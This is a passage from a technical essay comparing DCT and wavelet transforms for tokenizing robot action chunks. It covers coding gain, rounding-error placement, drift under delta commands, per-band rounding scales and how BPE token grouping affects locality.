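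Slower movements are less of a problem. A finest-level Haar coefficient rounds to zero if the joint moves by less than 0.071 per step. FAST's normalized range is 2 units wide, so this happens for any joint moving at a constant speed that would take more than 28 steps to cross the range. When a joint moves steadily from −1 to 1 over a 32-step chunk, all 16 of the finest Haar coefficients round to zero. That leaves 15 coarser coefficients, compared with four for the global DCT.

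For the jump at the sixth step, the DCT needs all eight coefficients and Haar needs only four. A cosine has no sharp edge, so representing an abrupt change requires many cosines that cancel each other before and after it. In a Haar transform, a single jump affects at most one difference per level, plus the average, because all the other differences are between equal values.

Moving the jump one step earlier cuts Haar's coefficient count from four to two, because the jump now falls exactly between the two halves of the chunk, where Haar's coarsest difference has its edge. The DCT's count also falls, from eight to five, because the motion is now symmetric about its centre and every second cosine drops out. Over all seven jump positions, Haar needs two to four coefficients (3.4 on average) and the DCT needs five to eight (7.3 on average).

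A person demonstrating a grasp can hardly time it to within one step at 50 Hz, so two nearly identical demonstrations can produce different numbers of nonzero Haar coefficients. Haar still uses fewer coefficients than the DCT wherever the jump occurs.

The 5/3 wavelet, which predicts along straight lines, avoids most of Haar's trouble with the ramp, since its detail coefficients inside the ramp are zero at any speed. If the transform mirrors the signal at the end of the chunk, four of the eight coefficients are nonzero. If it extends the line instead, only two are, which is as few as a straight line with an arbitrary start and slope can have. With mirroring, the jump takes five coefficients in either position. (These counts also use a scale of 10, but the comparison is looser because the 5/3 wavelet isn't orthonormal.)

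IMT's *Wavelet-based image compression* (2020) notes that a wavelet's detail coefficients are zero where the signal is polynomial, up to a degree that depends on the wavelet. Haar removes only constant stretches, and the 5/3 wavelet also removes straight lines. Wavelets with longer filters can remove parabolas and cubics, but they span more of the signal.

### Coding gain

Engineers compare transforms over a whole class of signals by their coding gain. Binghamton University's *Transform Coding* defines it as the arithmetic mean of the coefficients' variances divided by their geometric mean:

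G = ( (1/N) · Σ σk² ) / ( Π σk² )^(1/N)

Here σk² is the variance of coefficient k over many signals. A rotation leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged, so the gain grows only if the variances become more unequal, with a few large coefficients and many small ones. For binning, whose coefficients are the values at each step, all the variances are equal and the gain is 1, or 0 decibels (dB).

If the rounding is fine, each additional bit per coefficient cuts the squared error to a quarter, a drop of 6.02 dB. Dividing a transform's coding gain in decibels by 6.02 therefore gives the number of bits per coefficient it saves over binning at the same error.

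The usual test signal is a first-order one, in which each value is a fixed multiple ρ of the previous value plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart then have correlation ρ^k. The best orthonormal transform for such a signal is the Karhunen–Loève transform, whose basis shapes come from the correlations themselves. It reaches a limit that every orthonormal transform obeys, since the product of the variances cannot fall below the determinant of the signal's covariance matrix. For a first-order signal with variance 1, that determinant is (1 − ρ²)^(N−1), so the highest possible gain is

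G = (1 − ρ²)^(−(N−1)/N)

With ρ = 0.95 and N = 8, this comes to 8.85 dB. *DCT Approximations Based on Chen's Factorization* (Tablada, da Silveira et al., 2022) gives 8.8462 dB for the optimum and 8.8259 dB for the DCT, a difference of 0.02 dB. The two are close because the optimal transform tends to the DCT as ρ approaches 1, a result that *Direct Factorization of the Karhunen-Loève Transform of AR(1) Sources* (2026) credits to Clarke.

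For Haar, the same calculation gives a variance of 7.025 for the average, 0.487 for the coarsest difference, 0.144 for each of the two middle differences and 0.05 for each of the four finest. The gain is 7.94 dB, which is 0.88 dB less than the DCT's. Haar therefore gives up about 0.15 of the 1.47 bits per coefficient that the DCT saves over binning.

That comparison gives both transforms the same 8 steps, so it measures the cost of Haar's shapes. To measure the cost of locality, the comparison has to be with a transform of the whole chunk. The formula for the optimum gives 9.79 dB for 32 steps. The global DCT should come very close to this, since *An Orthogonal 16-point Approximate DCT for Image and Video Compression* (2016) lists 9.46 dB for the 16-step DCT, against an optimum of 9.48. The other gains in this table follow from the 8-step figures and the Haar variances:

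| Transform of a 32-step chunk, ρ = 0.95 | Coding gain | Bits lost per coefficient against the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transform | 9.79 dB | 0 |
| Block DCT, 8 steps | 8.83 dB | 0.16 |
| Haar, all five levels | 8.24 dB | 0.26 |
| Haar, three levels | 7.94 dB | 0.31 |
| Binning | 0 dB | 1.63 |

On this measure, cutting the chunk into blocks of 8 steps keeps about nine tenths of the saving. The loss of 0.16 bit per step adds up to 5 bits per dimension over 32 steps, compared with 8 bits for a full Haar transform. A token from a vocabulary of 1,024 can carry at most 10 bits, so 5 bits is at least half a token. FAST uses just under four tokens per dimension for a second of shirt folding, so half a token more would be noticeable, but the total would still be far below the 50 that binning needs.

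These figures depend on the signal model. *Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups* (2026) tests 8-step transforms on signals in which each value depends on the previous two. The DCT reaches 99% of the optimal gain for one of these signals but only 80% for another, in which each value resembles the one two steps earlier but is uncorrelated with the one just before it. Robot arms do not move like the second signal, except perhaps when they vibrate.

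A first-order signal also favours Haar because its successive changes are almost uncorrelated (−0.025 at ρ = 0.95), whereas an arm that is moving left usually keeps moving left. Such persistent movement resembles the ramp, on which Haar did badly, so Haar probably loses more than 0.26 bit on smooth reaches.

### When most coefficients are zero

The conversion from decibels to bits assumes fine rounding, and *High-Rate Transform Coding* (2000) estimates that this requires at least about one bit for every coefficient. FAST can use fewer, even on average. A second of shirt folding has 700 coefficients and takes 53 tokens, which carry at most 530 bits, or 0.76 bits per coefficient. Most coefficients are zeros that use almost no bits, while a few large ones use most of the total.

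Mallat and Falzon (1998), in *Analysis of Low Bit Rate Image Transform Coding*, compressed four test images with a wavelet transform and found that the error followed the fine-rounding formula only at rates above one bit per pixel. They showed that at low rates the error depends mainly on how well a basis approximates a signal with a few nonzero coefficients, which the encoder can choose separately for each signal.

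The Karhunen–Loève transform is the best choice if the encoder must keep the same coefficients for every signal, but Mallat and Falzon point out that this is not guaranteed if the encoder can keep whichever coefficients are largest. For signals made of smooth pieces with sudden breaks between them, such as a reach that ends in an abrupt grasp, wavelets minimize the worst error over the whole class.

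*High-Rate Transform Coding* also proves that the Karhunen–Loève transform remains optimal at low rates if the signal is Gaussian. The DCT's advantage on first-order signals therefore depends on the kind of motion as well as on fine rounding. Motion may look like Gaussian noise with a certain correlation, or like smooth pieces separated by sudden breaks. Averages over many chunks cannot distinguish the two, because a sudden break at a random time can produce the same correlations as steady noise.

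Counting nonzero coefficients leaves out the bits needed to record their positions. Four nonzero coefficients in a list of 32 can occupy 35,960 different sets of positions, so specifying one set takes about 15 bits. With the DCT, the nonzero coefficients of a smooth motion are near the start of the list, so recording their positions takes very few bits. With Haar, the positions depend on when the motion changes, but the coefficients for a single jump lie directly under one another, one per level. Specifying one of the 31 possible jump times therefore takes only 5 bits and determines all of their positions.

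### Wavelets on recorded human motion

Animators have long compressed joint angles with wavelets. In *Adapting Wavelet Compression to Human Motion Capture Clips*, Beaudoin, Poulin and van de Panne (2007) compressed 15 recordings of people running, jumping and performing other actions, sampled 120 times a second. Each recording consists of 62 signals, nearly all of them joint angles. They transformed each signal separately along time, as FAST does, then kept the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

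Beaudoin and colleagues reached an average compression ratio of about 25:1 without visible artifacts, with an error of up to half a centimetre in weighted joint positions. Much of this ratio comes from the uncompressed format, which used 32 bits per number and 120 samples a second, a higher rate than most human movement needs. They cite earlier work in which keeping fewer frames gave 12:1 on the same database. For robots, a more useful figure is the share of coefficients they kept, roughly one in 15, or about eight per signal for each second of motion.

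They used smooth, cubic wavelets because lower-degree wavelets left artifacts in the reconstructed motion. This agrees with the ramp example and counts against using Haar, and to a lesser extent the 5/3 wavelet, for arm joints.

Beaudoin and colleagues gained more from choosing which joints should receive the coefficients. An error in the hip matters more than one in a finger because it moves the whole leg. A search that accounted for this raised the compression of a running clip from 16:1 to 29:1 with the same wavelet and the same position error. The clip lasts little more than a second, about as long as an action chunk. FAST applies one rounding scale to every dimension, so robot tokenizers may be able to make a similar saving, whichever transform they use.

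At higher compression, the first artifact was feet sliding on the ground. The average position error was still small, but viewers notice when a foot moves while it should be standing still, so contact needed more precision than the average suggested. Storing separate corrections for the feet removed the sliding and raised the compression ratio to 35:1, even though it took six additional signals.

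None of this shows how wavelets compare with the DCT. Beaudoin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary wavelet compression and with principal component analysis, which exploits correlations between joints instead of smoothness over time. *Human Motion Capture Data* (2014) states in its abstract that techniques borrowed directly from image and video coding, including the DCT, do not work well on motion capture. However, the bases it proposes are computed from the data and need not be local.

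### Energy and task success on robots

The energy in robot actions is also concentrated at low frequencies. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a DCT to action chunks from two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. The lowest-frequency coefficients, about 30% of the total, held 90% of the energy.

They then tested whether the remaining 10% matters, on a real robot that pushed a dart into a target. They took one successful demonstration, cut it into 64-step chunks, set the highest frequencies to zero and replayed the result. With 32 or more of the 64 coefficients, the dart landed near the centre. With 16 to 24, it still hit the target, but less accurately. With 12 or fewer, it increasingly fell short and eventually missed, although the arm always moved in the right direction. Keeping 24 coefficients (37.5%) therefore lost some accuracy,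 even though 30% held most of the energy in simulation.

The dart test removed fine detail from the whole chunk at once. Most of the approach probably didn't need that detail, and a local transform could have discarded it there and kept it for the insertion. Cao and colleagues did not try this, so we can only guess how many coefficients it would save.

Cao and colleagues' own policy, Causal Spectral Policy, predicts the low-frequency coefficients first and then uses them to predict the high-frequency ones. It outputs the coefficients as real numbers, not tokens. On 90 simulated tasks with 16-step chunks, it succeeded in 91.6% of trials. Reversing the order lowered the success rate to 80.3%, even though the instruction was available at both stages. Wavelets also sort a motion from coarse to fine, so they could keep this order, whereas a block DCT would first have to collect the averages of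 all its blocks.

Cao and colleagues left the gripper out of the DCT and predicted its commands step by step. They don't explain why, but the choice fits the example of the jump, which cosines represent poorly.

In *Frequency Reparameterization and Anchored Residuals for Flow Matching Robot Policies*, a student report for a Stanford course, Zhao and Jung (2026) looked more closely at how energy relates to success. They trained flow-matching policies on four simulated tasks with 16-step chunks. Each policy predicted the raw actions, all 16 DCT coefficients, or only the 4, 8 or 12 largest coefficients in each chunk. In the demonstrations, the first 4 coefficients held at least 97% of the energy on every task.

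The share of energy in the first 4 coefficients did not predict how often a policy succeeded. That share was highest, at 99.7%, on Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Yet the policy with 4 coefficients succeeded in 68% of Push-T trials, compared with 84% for the one with 12 coefficients and 86% for the one with raw actions. On a task that involves fitting a square nut over a peg, the policy with 4 coefficients did better than the one with raw actions, succeeding in 68% of trials compared with 24%.

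These success rates are rough because each comes from 50 trials of a policy that Zhao and Jung trained once. Over three training runs, the success rate of the 4-coefficient policy for the nut task ranged from 32% to 90%. The largest gap they report between policies that keep the same number of coefficients is 19 percentage points, between two ways of choosing 8 coefficients for a peg-insertion task. That gap depends on a reported success rate of 55%, which is impossible with 50 trials. Their conclusion that energy is a poor guide is still plausible, partly because the average position over the chunk holds 80 to 93% of the energy in their data. A high percentage therefore mostly reflects where the arm is, not how it moves. The next three coefficients hold about 84 to 98% of the remaining energy.

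Zhao and Jung's most relevant finding for local transforms is that high-frequency energy is concentrated in certain chunks and certain action dimensions. In a task where the robot picks up a can, chunks in which the gripper opened or closed had 7.9% of their energy above the first four coefficients, compared with 0.8% in the other chunks. For the nut task, the figures were 4.0% and 0.6%. The gripper's own signal accounted for much of the difference, while the wrist's rotation had almost no high-frequency energy in either case. Zhao and Jung compared whole chunks, however, so their results don't show how narrowly the energy is concentrated within the 16 steps.

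*FreqPolicy* similarly observes that manipulation tasks of different complexity need different precision across frequency bands. A single cutoff for all tasks, dimensions and moments will usually keep too much detail in some places and too little in others.

### Which motions favour which transform

The counts below extend the earlier example to a 32-step chunk, again with a rounding scale of 10. They are hand calculations for idealized motions, not measurements on robot data.

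| Motion | Global DCT | Block DCT, 8 steps | Haar, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding still at 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Steady movement from −1 to 1 over the whole chunk | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Still at 0, then steady movement to 1 in the last 8 steps | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 at the 22nd step | 29 | 9 | 6 |

The global DCT does best on a long, smooth reach, which is the most common kind of motion in many demonstrations. The block DCT does best when a joint waits and then moves smoothly, if the movement fits in one block. If the movement began four steps earlier, it would span two blocks and need more coefficients. Haar does best on the jump but worst on both smooth movements.

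The differences between rows are much larger than the fraction of a bit that separates the transforms in coding gain, so the number of coefficients a tokenizer needs will depend on how often each kind of motion occurs. For arm joints, the global DCT or a smooth wavelet is the safer choice, because most of their chunks contain continuous movement. For a gripper that only opens and closes, Haar would need about a fifth as many coefficients as the DCT in the example.

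FAST already transforms each dimension separately, so a designer could give the gripper a Haar transform and leave the arm's DCT unchanged. The policy wouldn't have to predict which transform to use, because the choice would be fixed for each dimension. On a 7-dimension arm with one gripper, this would make only the gripper's coefficients more local. The arm's coefficients would still describe the whole chunk, and making them local too would require extra coefficients on every long reach.

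## Where rounding error lands in the motion

Two tokenizers with the same total rounding error can produce quite different robot motion. One may leave a joint slightly off at every step, while the other follows the demonstration closely except for a jolt just before contact. If the transform is orthonormal, the total depends only on the size of the coefficient errors. The choice of transform determines which steps those errors affect.

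### The same total in every basis

Let b(k, t) be the value of basis shape k at step t, and let e(k) be the rounding error in its coefficient. The decoder adds up the basis shapes, so the error in the decoded motion at step t is

r(t) = Σ e(k) · b(k, t), summed over k

Squaring r(t) and adding up the squares over all steps gives a term e(k) · e(j) · Σ b(k, t) · b(j, t) for every pair of shapes k and j. In an orthonormal basis, that last sum is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise, so only the squares remain:

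Σ r(t)² = Σ e(k)²

By Parseval's identity, an orthonormal transform preserves total squared error, so rounding the coefficients causes the same total squared error in the motion. This applies to FAST as people run it, because its published code, *processing_action_tokenizer.py*, uses the orthonormal DCT for both encoding and decoding. At FAST's rounding scale of 10, rounding changes each coefficient by at most 0.05. In a 32-step chunk, the total squared error in one dimension is therefore at most 32 × 0.05² = 0.08, and the same limit holds for Haar or a block DCT at that scale.

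The next table shows where rounding error appears in the motion. The figures follow from the definitions of the transforms for a 32-step chunk, and e is the error in a coefficient.

| Transform | Steps that one wrong coefficient changes | Largest change at one step | Largest error at one step if every coefficient is off by e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding each step by itself | 1 | 1.00e | 1.0e |
| Haar, finest difference | 2 | 0.71e | 2.2e (all five levels) |
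| Block DCT, 8 steps | 8 | 0.49e | 2.6e |
| Global DCT | 32 | 0.25e | 5.1e |

If a single coefficient is wrong, a local transform confines the error to a few steps but makes it larger there. When every coefficient has a rounding error, the global DCT has the larger worst-case error at a single step, as the last column shows. Each of its 32 coefficients affects every step, so in the worst case their errors all push one step in the same direction and add up to 5.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.26, about an eighth of the normalized range. With Haar, only six coefficients affect each step, and the worst case is 0.11.

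Such alignments are rare. If the rounding errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error at every step is the same for all of these transforms, about 0.029 at a scale of 10. But a coefficient that rounds to zero has an error equal to its value. Many coefficients in a chunk are small enough for this to happen, so their errors depend on the motion.

### A brief correction

Suppose a joint stays at 0 for a 32-step chunk except for one step, when it moves to 0.15 and back. This might be a small correction during an insertion. No cosine in the global DCT exceeds 0.25, so no coefficient exceeds 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 in magnitude. Scaling by 10 raises that limit to only 0.375, so every coefficient rounds to zero and the decoded joint doesn't move.

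At each level, one Haar difference covers the blip. From fine to coarse, the scaled values of these differences are 1.06, 0.75, 0.53, 0.375 and 0.27, and the average of the whole chunk is also 0.27. The first three round to 1, and the rest, including the average, round to 0. The decoder rebuilds a peak of 0.1 × (0.707 + 0.5 + 0.354) ≈ 0.156, slightly higher than the original. It also adds errors of up to 0.035 at the seven steps around the peak. The total squared error is 0.0057, compared with 0.0225 for the DCT, which loses the blip completely. An 8-step block DCT also keeps the blip, with five nonzero coefficients, but overshoots to 0.21.

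Parseval's identity still holds here. The DCT's total error is larger because it splits the blip into 32 coefficients that all round to zero. At this rounding scale, a global DCT erases any single-step blip smaller than about 0.2, while Haar erases only those smaller than 0.07. The DCT's threshold grows with the square root of the chunk length, reaching 0.25 for 50 steps. Doubling the rounding scale to 20 would preserve the blip, but with 18 nonzero coefficients.

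The result is less clean when the joint is also moving. Suppose the movement alone gives a scaled DCT coefficient of 2.3 and the blip adds 0.3. The sum rounds to 3 instead of 2, so the blip leaves a faint ripple across the whole chunk. In smooth motion, this mostly happens to the first few coefficients, because the others are close to zero. Haar's result is also fragile, because a slight opposing slope would make the smallest of its three surviving coefficients, 0.53, round to zero and lower the peak to 0.12.

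Whether losing the blip matters depends on its cause. If the person demonstrating the task twitched, the DCT has cleaned up the data.

### Ripples, jumps and staircases

Audio engineers call the global DCT's typical artefact pre-echo. When a coder rounds the coefficients of a window containing a castanet click, the error spreads over the whole window, and listeners hear a faint noise before the click. The click masks most of the noise after it.

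A hand calculation shows the same effect in an action chunk. In this example, a command jumps from 0 to 0.3 at the 17th of 32 steps, and its DCT coefficients are rounded at a scale of 10. All coefficients from number 18 upwards round to zero, and several of the others round up. Two steps before the jump, the decoded command is −0.083, an error of more than a quarter of the jump's height in the wrong direction. Smaller ripples extend back to the first step, where the command is −0.029. If the robot executes 16 steps before querying the policy again, it carries out all of these ripples but stops before the jump that caused them.

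With 8-step blocks, the two blocks before the jump contain only zeros and decode to exact zeros. A jump in the middle of a block would still cause ripples, but only within that block.

Block transforms have a different weakness at their borders. If a joint moves steadily from −1 to 1 over 32 steps, its command should advance by 0.065 at every step. After rounding, each 8-step block keeps only its average and a single half-wave of cosine, which flattens out at both ends. The decoded command advances by 0.030 at the last step of the first block and then by 0.138 across the border to the next, so the joint slows down and then lurches at each border.

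Haar turns the same movement into a staircase. All of its finest differences round to zero, so the decoded command stays still for one step and advances by 0.10 to 0.18 at the next. At 50 Hz, the commanded position would stop and start 25 times a second. The joint's controller would probably smooth out some of this, but it might also pass some on as vibration.

The MDCT's overlapping windows reduce jumps at block edges because each rounding error fades out with its window, but the error also covers twice as many steps. The 5/3 wavelet avoids staircases because its decoder fills in missing detail along straight lines, so an error in a coarse coefficient bends the path gradually.

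A small total error can also hide damage to one important command. *PRIME W0* (2026) describes a learned tokenizer whose reconstructed gripper often oscillated between open and closed at a single position instead of grasping cleanly. Errors in the gripper's direction barely raised the mean squared error because the decoded width stayed close to the true one. The remedy was an extra training loss that penalizes movement in the wrong direction. Fixed transforms have no training loss, so a designer would have to check the decoded gripper commands separately or leave the gripper out of the transform.

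### When errors add up into position

So far, each command has been a position, so an error at one step doesn't change the next target. Many robots instead take delta commands, which are small changes in position. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) defines them as increments from the pose the robot has reached when the command is sent. A slip or a lag therefore shifts every later target, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out, whereas absolute targets let the robot correct the error at the next step. Errors accumulate in the same way with velocity commands, such as the joint velocities Pertsch and colleagues used for their DROID policy.

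Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, use a triangular matrix of ones to describe how command errors accumulate. The matrix turns the list of command errors into a list of position errors, because the position error after each step is the sum of all the command errors so far. For a chunk of k steps, this can increase the overall size of the error (the square root of the sum of squares) by a factor of up to about (2k + 1)/π, which is 21 for 32 steps. This worst case needs errors that mostly point the same way. If the errors are independent, the factor for 32 steps is about 4.

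In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for FAST on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They encoded and decoded demonstrations, then replayed them with no policy to correct errors. FAST reproduced each action to within 1 mm, but the arm drifted by about 40 mm per episode, and 90% of the replays succeeded. Errors of at most 1 mm must point the same way for at least 40 steps to add up to that drift, so they cannot all have cancelled. A live policy sees new images at every query and can correct some of the drift.

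Rounding produces errors of the same sign whenever a movement is slow and steady. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the arm moves 3.4 mm per step, but the symbols represent multiples of 10 mm. Each motion rounds to zero, so after three steps the decoded position is 10.2 mm behind the intended one.

A global DCT can lose slow movement in the same way. If a velocity command stays at 0.008 for 32 steps, its constant coefficient is 0.008 × √32 = 0.045, which rounds to zero at a scale of 10. The decoded joint stays still in this chunk and every later one with the same command. Short blocks are worse because their constant coefficients are smaller. An 8-step block's is half as large, so it loses steady velocities of up to 0.018, compared with 0.009 for the global DCT and for a full Haar transform.

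The effect of a wrong coefficient on position also depends on how much of the chunk the robot executes. Suppose that coefficient k of a global DCT has an error e, with k at least 1. After h of H steps, the error in position is

e · √(2/H) · sin(πkh/H) / ( 2 · sin(πk/(2H)) )

At the end of the chunk, h = H and the first sine is zero, so an error in any coefficient except the constant one cancels completely. An error in the constant coefficient shifts the final position by e · √H. If the robot stops halfway, errors in the even-numbered non-constant coefficients still cancel, but errors in the odd-numbered ones do not. For H = 32, an error in the first non-constant coefficient then leaves an offset of 2.5e, nearly as much as the 2.8e from the constant coefficient.

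If the robot stops after 8 of the DROID policy's 15 steps, the largest possible rounding error in the first coefficient shifts a joint by 0.087, roughly the distance the joint covers in 6 milliseconds at the 99th-percentile speed. This shift is small for one chunk, but it can build up over many.

An error in a Haar difference adds as much in one half of its support as it subtracts in the other, so it cancels once the robot has executed all the steps in that support. After 16 of 32 steps, only errors in the average and the coarsest difference leave an offset. This locality does not reduce the typical drift, because by Parseval's identity again, independent coefficient errors of equal size produce the same average squared offset after 16 steps in any orthonormal basis. The offset comes from two coefficients with Haar and 17 with the DCT, although the first two DCT coefficients account for 91%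 of the average squared offset.

Two remedies work better than changing the transform. One is to use chunk-wise deltas, which Feng and colleagues recommend. These measure every target from the robot's position at the start of the chunk, so errors don't add up within a chunk. In tests where a real arm touched a cube, picked up a cup and moved it, policies with chunk-wise deltas scored at least 10% higher on average than policies with step-by-step deltas. Those policies output continuous numbers, so the tests concern prediction errors, not rounding. A DCT or wavelet tokenizer could use chunk-wise deltas unchanged.

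To correct for rounding error, Dong and colleagues' encoder tracks the decoded position and adds the leftover error to the next motion before rounding it. In the 3.4 mm example, the second step must cover 6.8 mm, which rounds to 10 mm and leaves the arm 3.2 mm ahead. The third step then rounds to zero, leaving an error of 0.2 mm. In their replay test, drift stayed below 5 mm and 97% of the replays succeeded. However, their tokenizer works step by step and doesn't use a transform. A chunk tokenizer could similarly carry the leftover error from one executed chunk to the next, but nobody appears to have tested this.

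### A separate rounding scale for each band

FAST uses one rounding scale for all coefficients, and Pertsch and colleagues found that the scale's exact value didn't matter much. JPEG instead divides each frequency's coefficient by its own constant before rounding. *A Survey of Data Compression Algorithms and their Applications* (2025) explains that people see small differences in brightness over a large area more easily than the exact strength of rapid variations, so JPEG rounds high frequencies more coarsely, which turns many of them into zeros.

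With an orthonormal transform and fine rounding, using one scale for all coefficients gives the lowest total squared error for a given number of bits. Halving the distance between levels for half of the coefficients and doubling it for the rest keeps the number of bits the same but multiplies the average squared error by (¼ + 4)/2 = 2.125. Separate scales are worthwhile only if some errors do more harm than others, or if the transform isn't orthonormal.

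The 5/3 wavelet is not orthonormal, so it needs separate scales. As computed by its lifting steps, an error e in one of the finest coefficients adds 0.72e² to the total squared error. The same error in an average after three levels adds 5.4e², because it affects many more time steps. To balance the two, the averages need a scale about 2.7 times as large.

Velocity commands are also a good reason to round coarse coefficients more finely, since errors in those coefficients cause most of the drift. Raising the scale of Haar's two coarsest coefficients from 10 to 40 cuts the typical offset after 16 of 32 steps to a quarter and adds about 4 bits per dimension. The same change to the first two DCT coefficients reduces the offset by a factor of about 2.6, because the other odd-numbered coefficients still contribute. The wavelet's advantage is modest, and it is greatest when the robot stops at one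 of Haar's edges.

The vocabulary size limits how large the scale can be. BPE starts with one symbol per integer, so KarlP's code does not train if the range from the smallest to the largest coefficient doesn't fit into the vocabulary of 1,024. In a 32-step chunk with commands from −1 to 1, the constant coefficient takes up to 115 different values at a scale of 10 and 453 at a scale of 40. At a scale of 100, it would take up to 1,133, which exceeds the vocabulary size.

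Rounding scales based only on the spread of the data can do harm. In *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) divided each coefficient by its standard deviation before rounding, so the coefficients that varied most got the coarsest steps. They compared the DCT with principal component analysis (PCA), whose basis shapes can mix several joints. PCA had the lower error with 256 levels per coefficient, but with four levels the DCT's error was 9 to 13% lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that coarse errors in PCA coefficients spread across several joints.

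Their rounding rule could also explain this. The four levels lie at ±1.67 and ±5 standard deviations, with none at zero. For a coefficient with a bell-shaped distribution, the average squared error is then about 1.12 times its variance, which is worse than dropping the coefficient. PCA concentrates more of the variance in the coefficients it keeps, so rounding them causes more error.

A tokenizer could also learn its scales. *JPEG-Inspired Cloud-Edge Holography* (2025) trains a table of 64 divisors, each between 1 and 255, for 8-by-8 blocks of an image. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training procedure computes updates to the table as if rounding left the numbers unchanged. A robot tokenizer could learn a divisor for each band of each joint the same way, but the training loss would have to reflect what matters for the task. A loss that measured only total squared error would do little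 to move an orthonormal transform away from equal scales, at least when the rounding steps are small.

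## From coefficients to a token sequence

A robot policy predicts tokens, and one token can stand for several coefficients. Changing that token changes every time step that any of those coefficients affects. For example, if one Haar difference covers steps 1 and 2 and another covers steps 31 and 32, a token that stands for both affects both ends of the chunk. Whether tokens are local therefore depends on the transform and also on which coefficients the tokenizer groups together, the order in which it lists them, and whether each position in the sequence always has the same meaning.

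### How BPE undoes locality

In FAST, BPE already merges coefficients of different action dimensions. With a local transform, it can also merge coefficients of different moments. Suppose a designer replaces FAST's DCT with a five-level Haar transform and changes nothing else. A chunk of 32 steps and 7 dimensions then becomes a list of 224 integers, ordered from the 7 averages to the 112 finest differences. Within each level, the integers are ordered by time and then by dimension. The last integer of the second-finest level belongs to the gripper and covers steps 29 to 32. The next integer belongs to the arm's first dimension and covers steps 1 and 2. If both are usually zero, BPE can merge them into a token that mixes two dimensions, two scales and the two ends of the chunk.

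Long merges reduce locality the most. In smooth motion, nearly all of the 112 finest differences round to zero, and BPE can build a single token for the whole run. This compresses very well, but the token spans the entire chunk. If the wrist makes a small correction at step 20, one of the zeros becomes a 1 and BPE divides the run differently. Several new tokens replace the old one, and some of them describe only steps where nothing has changed.

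*TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda et al., 2026) points out that BPE's token boundaries need not have any physical meaning. Several token sequences can also decode to the same integers, since two zeros can be one token for the pair or two single tokens. A policy normally sees only one of these sequences in training. Shirai and colleagues compared a policy's loss on the usual sequence with its loss on 63 equivalent ones. The loss was consistently higher on the equivalents because the policy had learned the arbitrary boundaries along with the motion.

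They address this by training on a randomly chosen version each time. With all the LIBERO demonstrations, this made little difference (91.4% success against 90.9%), but with a sixteenth of them, it raised success from 36.0% to 42.8%. So arbitrary boundaries seem to matter most when data are scarce. A layout with one token per coefficient avoids the problem, because each set of coefficients has only one token sequence.

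### Keeping the blocks apart

Grouping coefficients by position has a precedent in computer vision. Zhu and Soricut (2024), in *Wavelet-Based Image Tokenizer for Vision Transformers*, apply a wavelet transform to an image and combine all the coefficients for each small region, across scales and colour channels, into one token. With two wavelet levels, 24 coefficients describe a region of 4 by 4 pixels. Each further level cuts the number of tokens to a quarter but makes each token's position less precise. Setting the block length in a robot tokenizer involves the same trade-off.

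Zhu and Soricut mention that a DCT gave worse results in their initial experiments. However, their tokens are vectors that a network takes as input but never has to predict, so they don't have to come from a finite vocabulary. The regions are also strictly separate only with Haar, because longer wavelets extend into neighbouring regions.

The same grouping would work for robot motion. In a hypothetical, untested layout, the tokenizer cuts a chunk of 32 steps and 7 dimensions into four blocks of 8 steps and transforms each block with a DCT or a three-level Haar transform. It lists each block's 8 × 7 = 56 coefficients from coarse to fine, with the joints side by side. BPE merges integers only within a block, much as many text tokenizers merge letters only within words. Each block ends with an end-of-block symbol, which JPEG also uses, to mark the remaining coefficients as zero. Every token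 then affects at most 8 steps, and the decoder can identify those steps by counting the end-of-block symbols before the token.

With 8-step blocks, the sequence would be about 52 tokens long. *OAT* (Liu, Han et al., 2026) reports that FAST needs 44.2 tokens on average for a LIBERO chunk of this size. By the coding-gain estimate, 8-step blocks need 5 bits more per dimension than the best transform of the whole chunk. Over seven dimensions that makes 35 bits, or 3.5 tokens if each token carries its maximum of 10 bits. The end-of-block symbols add at most four more tokens.

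This estimate is probably optimistic, because real tokens carry less information than their maximum and arms move more smoothly than the signal model assumes. A joint that moves steadily across the whole chunk needs eight nonzero coefficients with blocks and four with a global DCT. If every joint moved like this and the token count doubled along with the coefficient count, the chunk would take about 90 tokens. A plausible range is 50 to 90 tokens, compared with 224 for binning. Encoding recorded demonstrations would narrow this range and would not require a robot or a trained policy.

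### Sequence length

Liu and colleagues set three requirements for an action tokenizer. It should compress strongly, its decoder should turn every possible token sequence into a valid chunk, and its tokens should have an order that suits next-token prediction. Their tokenizer, OAT (Ordered Action Tokenization), is a neural network that encodes 32 steps as 8 tokens.

For one second of LIBERO at 20 Hz, *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) reports 140 tokens for binning, 24 for FAST+ and 9 for NAT, its own learned tokenizer. At the same rate, OAT's 8 tokens per chunk come to 5 per second, and the block layout's 50 to 90 per chunk come to between 31 and 56 per second. These figures depend on the assumed control rate. Shirai and colleagues run LIBERO at 10 Hz, so binning takes only 70 tokens per second in their tests.

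The block layout would thus produce a longer sequence than FAST+ but a much shorter one than binning. The learned tokenizers' sequences are much shorter still, partly because they keep less detail. OAT's 8 tokens come from a vocabulary of 1,000 and carry at most 80 bits, while FAST's 44 can carry 442. Jawaid and colleagues compared an earlier version of NAT, which used 28 tokens, with FAST, which averaged 29.8, and found that NAT's reconstruction error on LIBERO's arm actions was about one and a half times FAST's. A wavelet tokenizer with FAST's rounding scale would keep roughly FAST's precision, so it would have to round much more coarsely to match the learned tokenizers' length.

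### Wrong tokens and shifted coefficients

FAST does not meet the requirement that every sequence decode, because its tokens must unpack to exactly 224 integers for this chunk. If the policy outputs the token for five zeros instead of the one for four, the total becomes 225 and decoding fails.

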